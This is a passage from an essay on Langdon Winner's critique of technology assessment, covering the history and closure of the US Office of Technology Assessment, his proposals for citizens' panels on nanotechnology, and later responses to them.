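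Some of the material in *Autonomous Technology* dates from after the essay. Winner took the story of the Skolt herders and their snowmobiles from a book published in 1973. To support his own recommendations, he cited two pleas for simpler technology from the same year, Ivan Illich's *Tools for Conviviality* and E. F. Schumacher's *Small Is Beautiful*. He may have worked out the Luddite proposal in his doctoral dissertation, also from 1973.

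Bennett makes one good point about the lyric, which is that Van Vliet starts from the world he sees every day, much as Winner's experimenters would start from their own kitchens and driveways. But Van Vliet has already concluded that more is less, while the experimenters are supposed to wait before judging. Some of them may well go back to watching television at the end of the month.

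## Technology assessment after 1972 and Winner's later verdict

Two years after "On Criticizing Technology" appeared, La Porte cited it briefly in a note to his working paper on machines and structures. He recommended an anthology for its review of experience with technology assessment and told readers to compare Winner's essay. But the paper's subtitle was "bases for the political criticism of technology", and in it La Porte tried to work out which technologies citizens and legislators most needed to watch.

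He relied on a distinction between adaptive technologies such as buses, which follow people's changing values, and prescriptive ones such as rail lines, which commit society to a particular future. He took it from S. Zwerling's 1974 book on BART, the new rail system in the San Francisco Bay Area, which probably explains his choice of examples. La Porte wrote that designers usually decide that future with little involvement from the people who will live in it, and that often neither group notices. Later residents may find that no money is left for an alternative.

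La Porte also sorted technologies by whether they were machines or structures, and by whether they were privately or publicly funded. He wanted the widest political scrutiny for technologies that were both prescriptive and publicly funded. Buyers can judge a kitchen appliance mostly by its price and performance, but a public freeway through a city also raises questions about displaced residents, the environment and ugliness. The scheme doesn't work well for cars, which La Porte classed as adaptive even though he classed freeways as prescriptive. Earlier in the same paper, he had argued that replacing the internal combustion engine might be as hard as undoing the damage from freeways, since it meant destroying occupations rather than concrete. The 1969 academy panel had handled this better by treating cars, roads, dealers and insurance as one technology.

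La Porte was more hopeful than Winner about the new institutions. He thought environmental impact statements had already weakened the promoters of large projects, who could no longer keep the technical information to themselves. Citizens' groups could now read it and challenge a project before city governments, legislatures and courts, and he reported considerable success in making projects less destructive. Three years later, Winner complained that public relations guided many of these statements. Both men could be right, because opponents can check the figures in even a self-serving statement.

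La Porte called the OTA one of the most promising recent developments. It had been operating only since the start of 1974, so he thought it too soon to judge and expected no dramatic improvement for some time. But it might fill a gap he had identified. Congress tried to control weapons and space projects through the budget, and the reviewers knew very little about the available choices or their possible consequences.

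### Two decades of the OTA

The OTA produced nearly 750 assessments and other papers, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's fact sheet. In 1995 it had about 200 staff and a budget of $22 million, or $37 million in 2019 dollars. The Congressional Research Service, which answers legislators' questions on every subject, received $125 million in 2019.

The office's second director, Russell Peterson, a former Republican governor of Delaware, wanted it to choose more of its own subjects. He published a list of priorities, ranging from uses of technology in space to its effects on productivity, inflation and employment. The encyclopedia article *Office of Technology Assessment* describes his program as truer to the original idea of early warning than the cautious service to congressional committees, which had disappointed some critics. But the office was designed to serve the legislators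 who funded it, and a director who pursued his own list risked neglecting them.

Winner attended a couple of the OTA's meetings. He later recalled that university researchers and think-tank experts sat at an inner rectangle of tables, while observers, often from business firms or other organizations with a stake in the subject, sat in a larger rectangle of chairs around them. At one meeting in Washington, participants spent a day discussing the privacy of personal data in government and corporate mainframes. As Winner remembered it, the observers had no objection to technology assessment as long as Congress did not limit profitable plans. His memories of a couple of meetings, decades later, are weak evidence about the office's work as a whole. However, the academy panel had worried about this advantage for organized interests and had wanted spokesmen for people who had none.

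Winner and others argued for bringing ordinary citizens into the work of the Office of Technology Assessment, but he said they never made much progress. He joined the Loka Institute, a small organization that Richard Sclove founded to supplement the office with independent citizens' forums.

Congress ended the OTA's funding in 1995, after the Republicans won control in November 1994, apart from a last appropriation to close the office down. It never repealed the Act. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, an essay written while the office was under threat, places the plan to abolish it within the party's Contract With America. The Senate Republican Policy Committee wanted to save money and streamline the government, and argued that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of the OTA's duties. The essay also points out that the critics of the 1990s raised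 much the same concerns as those who had doubted the proposal to create the office around 1970.

Winner blamed the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) on the belief that government should let markets decide. He thought the new Speaker of the House, Newt Gingrich, and his supporters wanted to stop the kind of public engagement that the office had made visible. A simpler explanation is that Republicans had promised to cut congressional staff, and the OTA was a small office whose work they thought others could do. Hostility to regulation may well have made it an attractive target. But Republicans can hardly have closed the office out of fear of citizen participation if, as Winner said, the office had never taken up that idea.

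### Treadmarks, risk and values

Winner had been more critical of technology assessment while the OTA still existed. In *The Whale and the Reactor*, he granted that assessors had noticed effects that others overlooked. But he thought they took the technology itself as given and studied only what it did to people. He compared them to someone who is run over by a bulldozer and then gets up to "carefully measure the treadmarks." When they made forecasts instead, they usually implied that the change would happen anyway and that people would have to adapt.

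He wanted them to study the ways of living that form around a technology while people are still building and adopting it. In one of his examples, a driver sees a neighbor walking down the street and wants to invite him to dinner. He honks, rolls down the window and shouts, but the startled neighbor cannot hear him. Another car honks from behind, and the driver has to move on. A study of accidents or traffic flow would miss this, though small changes like this make up much of what it means to live in a city full of cars.

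Winner's bulldozer joke is good, but a little unfair to an office that Congress had set up to give early warning. He did not name an assessment that contained the mistake he described.

Winner gave more detailed arguments in a chapter on the word "risk", which in the 1970s was replacing words such as "hazard" and "danger". If children walk to school past a deep open pit, he wrote, reasonable people agree that whoever is responsible should fill it or fence it. Once people call something a risk, they start asking how likely the harm is, what prevention would cost and why anyone who accepts the risk of driving a car should worry about it. The word also suggests a gamble that somebody has accepted in the hope of gain. Winner therefore advised environmentalists and consumer advocates to avoid the word where they could. Someone living near a toxic waste dump, for example, could talk about toxic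 waste instead.

One of Winner's cases was Love Canal, an abandoned chemical dump in New York State. In a study for the Environmental Protection Agency, the geneticist Dante Picciano concluded that the chemicals might have caused much of the apparent increase in chromosome damage among residents. But he urged caution about the results because he had no contemporary control group. Winner remarked that anyone studying the consequences of dumping chemicals had to be scrupulous, even though people could dump them recklessly.

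Changing the word would not have fixed Picciano's study, which lacked a control group. Winner's argument was stronger when he questioned whether a judgment about harm should have to meet the usual scientific standard of a five percent chance of error. A family living near the dump may lose much more than a scientist does by waiting for better data. Winner accepted "risk" as the right word where uncertainty was very great, as in early research on recombinant DNA, but he worried that people would keep asking only about safety when the subject became the genetic alteration of human beings.

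In another chapter, Winner attacked the word "values", which he thought turned reasons into mere preferences. Policy analysts who talked this way would either survey people's values and feed them into a decision as data, or hire philosophers to tell them which values were good. Winner admitted that organizations had mistakenly called on him as a "value expert". He also described how the Society for Religion in Higher Education replaced "Religion" with "Values" in its name, partly to qualify for federal grants. He concluded that nobody could be an expert on how people should live together, and that the inquiry "can and ought to include everyone." His later proposals for citizens' panels follow naturally from this view.

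### A jury for nanotechnology

On April 9, 2003, Winner put such a proposal to the House Committee on Science, which was considering a bill to fund nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. According to the hearing record, he said he knew too little to judge either the hopeful or the frightening forecasts, and doubted that anyone knew enough. He complained that researchers were developing powerful tools first and looking for uses afterward. He also argued that technologies are better when people can reverse their effects.

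Winner supported research on the social and ethical questions, but warned the committee against passing a "Nanoethicist Full Employment Act". He said bioethicists had a great deal to say about fascinating things but rarely said no. He wanted Congress to create small panels of ordinary citizens with no stake in the outcome, chosen much as courts choose juries. They would read documents, question the claims of researchers and advocates, deliberate and write reports with policy advice. He suggested they begin by asking whether military nanotechnology would make people safer and whether industrial uses would create or eliminate jobs. The National Science Foundation was already funding experimental panels of this kind.

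Winner argued in part that secrecy can lose a technology public support. Promoters of nuclear power had kept quiet about costs, safety and waste, and lost support when the problems came out. He also pointed to European countries' refusal of genetically modified food from the United States. Vicki Colvin, a chemist at Rice University, made a similar argument at the same hearing, and guessed that less than one percent of the year's nearly $1 billion for nanotechnology went to studying its social, ethical and environmental effects. The argument suited an audience that wanted the industry to succeed. But officials could also take it as a reason to hold panels to win acceptance for a technology, while Winner wanted citizens to be free to reject it.

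Winner did not name the OTA in his testimony, though Bennett thinks he alluded to it. Talbott and Winner (2003) reported in the newsletter *NetFuture* that the House included the proposed citizens' panels in the bill it passed that May. Winner heard during the summer that the Senate had removed them, but the final law restored some of the language and provided for regular public discussions through "citizens' panels, consensus conferences, and educational events, as appropriate". It also listed artificial intelligence "which exceeds human capacity" among the concerns that researchers should consider.

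On his blog, Technopolis (2004), Winner called this "one small step for American democracy." He also passed on Sclove's warning that the National Institutes of Health already held what it called consensus conferences, which were nothing like the open citizens' meetings of Danish technology assessment. The words "as appropriate" allowed the American version, since officials could arrange a few educational events and never convene a panel.

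### The Bernal lecture

When Winner accepted the Bernal Prize of the Society for Social Studies of Science in July 2020, he admitted that the OTA "was never especially consequential." He still regretted its closure, because its existence had suggested that a government might study new technologies in public and steer them toward the common good. His criticism and his regret are compatible, since critics can try to open up a technocratic office only while it exists.

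Winner went further and called the closure a precursor of the American failure to respond sensibly to Covid-19. He meant that in both cases politicians had put moneymaking ahead of informed public policy. The two cases may share that attitude, but this does not show that losing the OTA made the pandemic worse. The office had advised Congress, whereas Winner mainly complained about a president who ignored the experts he already had.

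Several similar bodies had survived and flourished in Europe. Winner's "hypothesis" was that countries with stronger traditions of social democracy allow the kind of civic engagement that technology assessment needs, while the American liberalism that began with the New Deal was too weak to support it. He compared this with the failure to create a single public health insurer in the United States. The idea is plausible, but he did not compare the European countries with one another, and they differ from the United States in many ways besides social democracy. Their parliaments' control over budgets, for example, might matter just as much.

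Winner proposed that the Democratic Party revive the OTA and add a citizens' council in each of the 435 congressional districts. The members, perhaps chosen at random, would do research and organize public debates about technological change. If each council had twelve members, like a jury, more than 5,000 people would take part, about 25 times the OTA's staff in 1995. He did not say how Congress would fund the councils or what it would be required to do with their conclusions.

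Bennett thought the moment was right because the pandemic was on people's minds and a sociologist of science held a senior White House post. He saw the councils as a way to bring direct democracy into a government institution. Wolin's theory that institutions tend to push direct self-government aside gives some reason to doubt that this would last. Winner had meanwhile lost hope for practical reasons. In a July 2021 postscript, he wrote that the prospect seemed "more remote than ever", mainly because the Republican Party no longer accepted ordinary negotiation.

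### What citizens would learn

Replying to the lecture in *Epistemological Luddism*, the German philosopher Nordmann (2021) argued that participation is not an end in itself and does not guarantee that anyone will learn anything. People first need an experience that makes their familiar technology look strange. Nordmann found such experiences in Winner's own work, in the collision between driver and pedestrian and the view that gave *The Whale and the Reactor* its title, a gray whale surfacing near a nuclear power plant on the California coast. Each shows side by side two ways of life that do not fit together.

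Nordmann presented this more as a reading of Winner than as an objection, and he connected it to epistemological Luddism, the experiment of unplugging a technology to learn from its absence. Winner told him in an interview that he had often set his students this exercise. They spent one week without a technology they depended on, wrote down what happened and discussed it in class.

Nordmann's point is a useful correction to the plan for 435 councils. Twelve citizens who listen to experts all day may only learn to repeat them. Members of a council on smartphones could give up their own phones for a week before hearing any testimony, so that they had something to ask about. This would not have worked for the nanotechnology panels, because people can't give up a technology that hardly exists yet. Those members would have had to rely on imagination, which Nordmann allows for, but which would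 have given them much less to check the experts against.

### Assessment without the OTA

Congress has since rebuilt some of the OTA's function inside its auditing agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The Congressional Research Service's *Technology Assessment in Congress* dates the first pilot assessments there to 2002. According to Sargent's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), the GAO had produced 16 assessments by 2019 and had opened a science and technology office that it planned to expand from 49 analysts to 140. Bills to restore the OTA's funding had not passed, and the R Street Institute's *Rebuilding a technology assessment office in Congress* noted lingering conservative doubts about the OTA's model and its "political baggage". The National Academy of Public Administration, which studied the question for Congress, advised strengthening the GAO and the Congressional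 Research Service and adding a congressional science and technology adviser. It did not evaluate reviving the OTA, because Congress was already building up the GAO.
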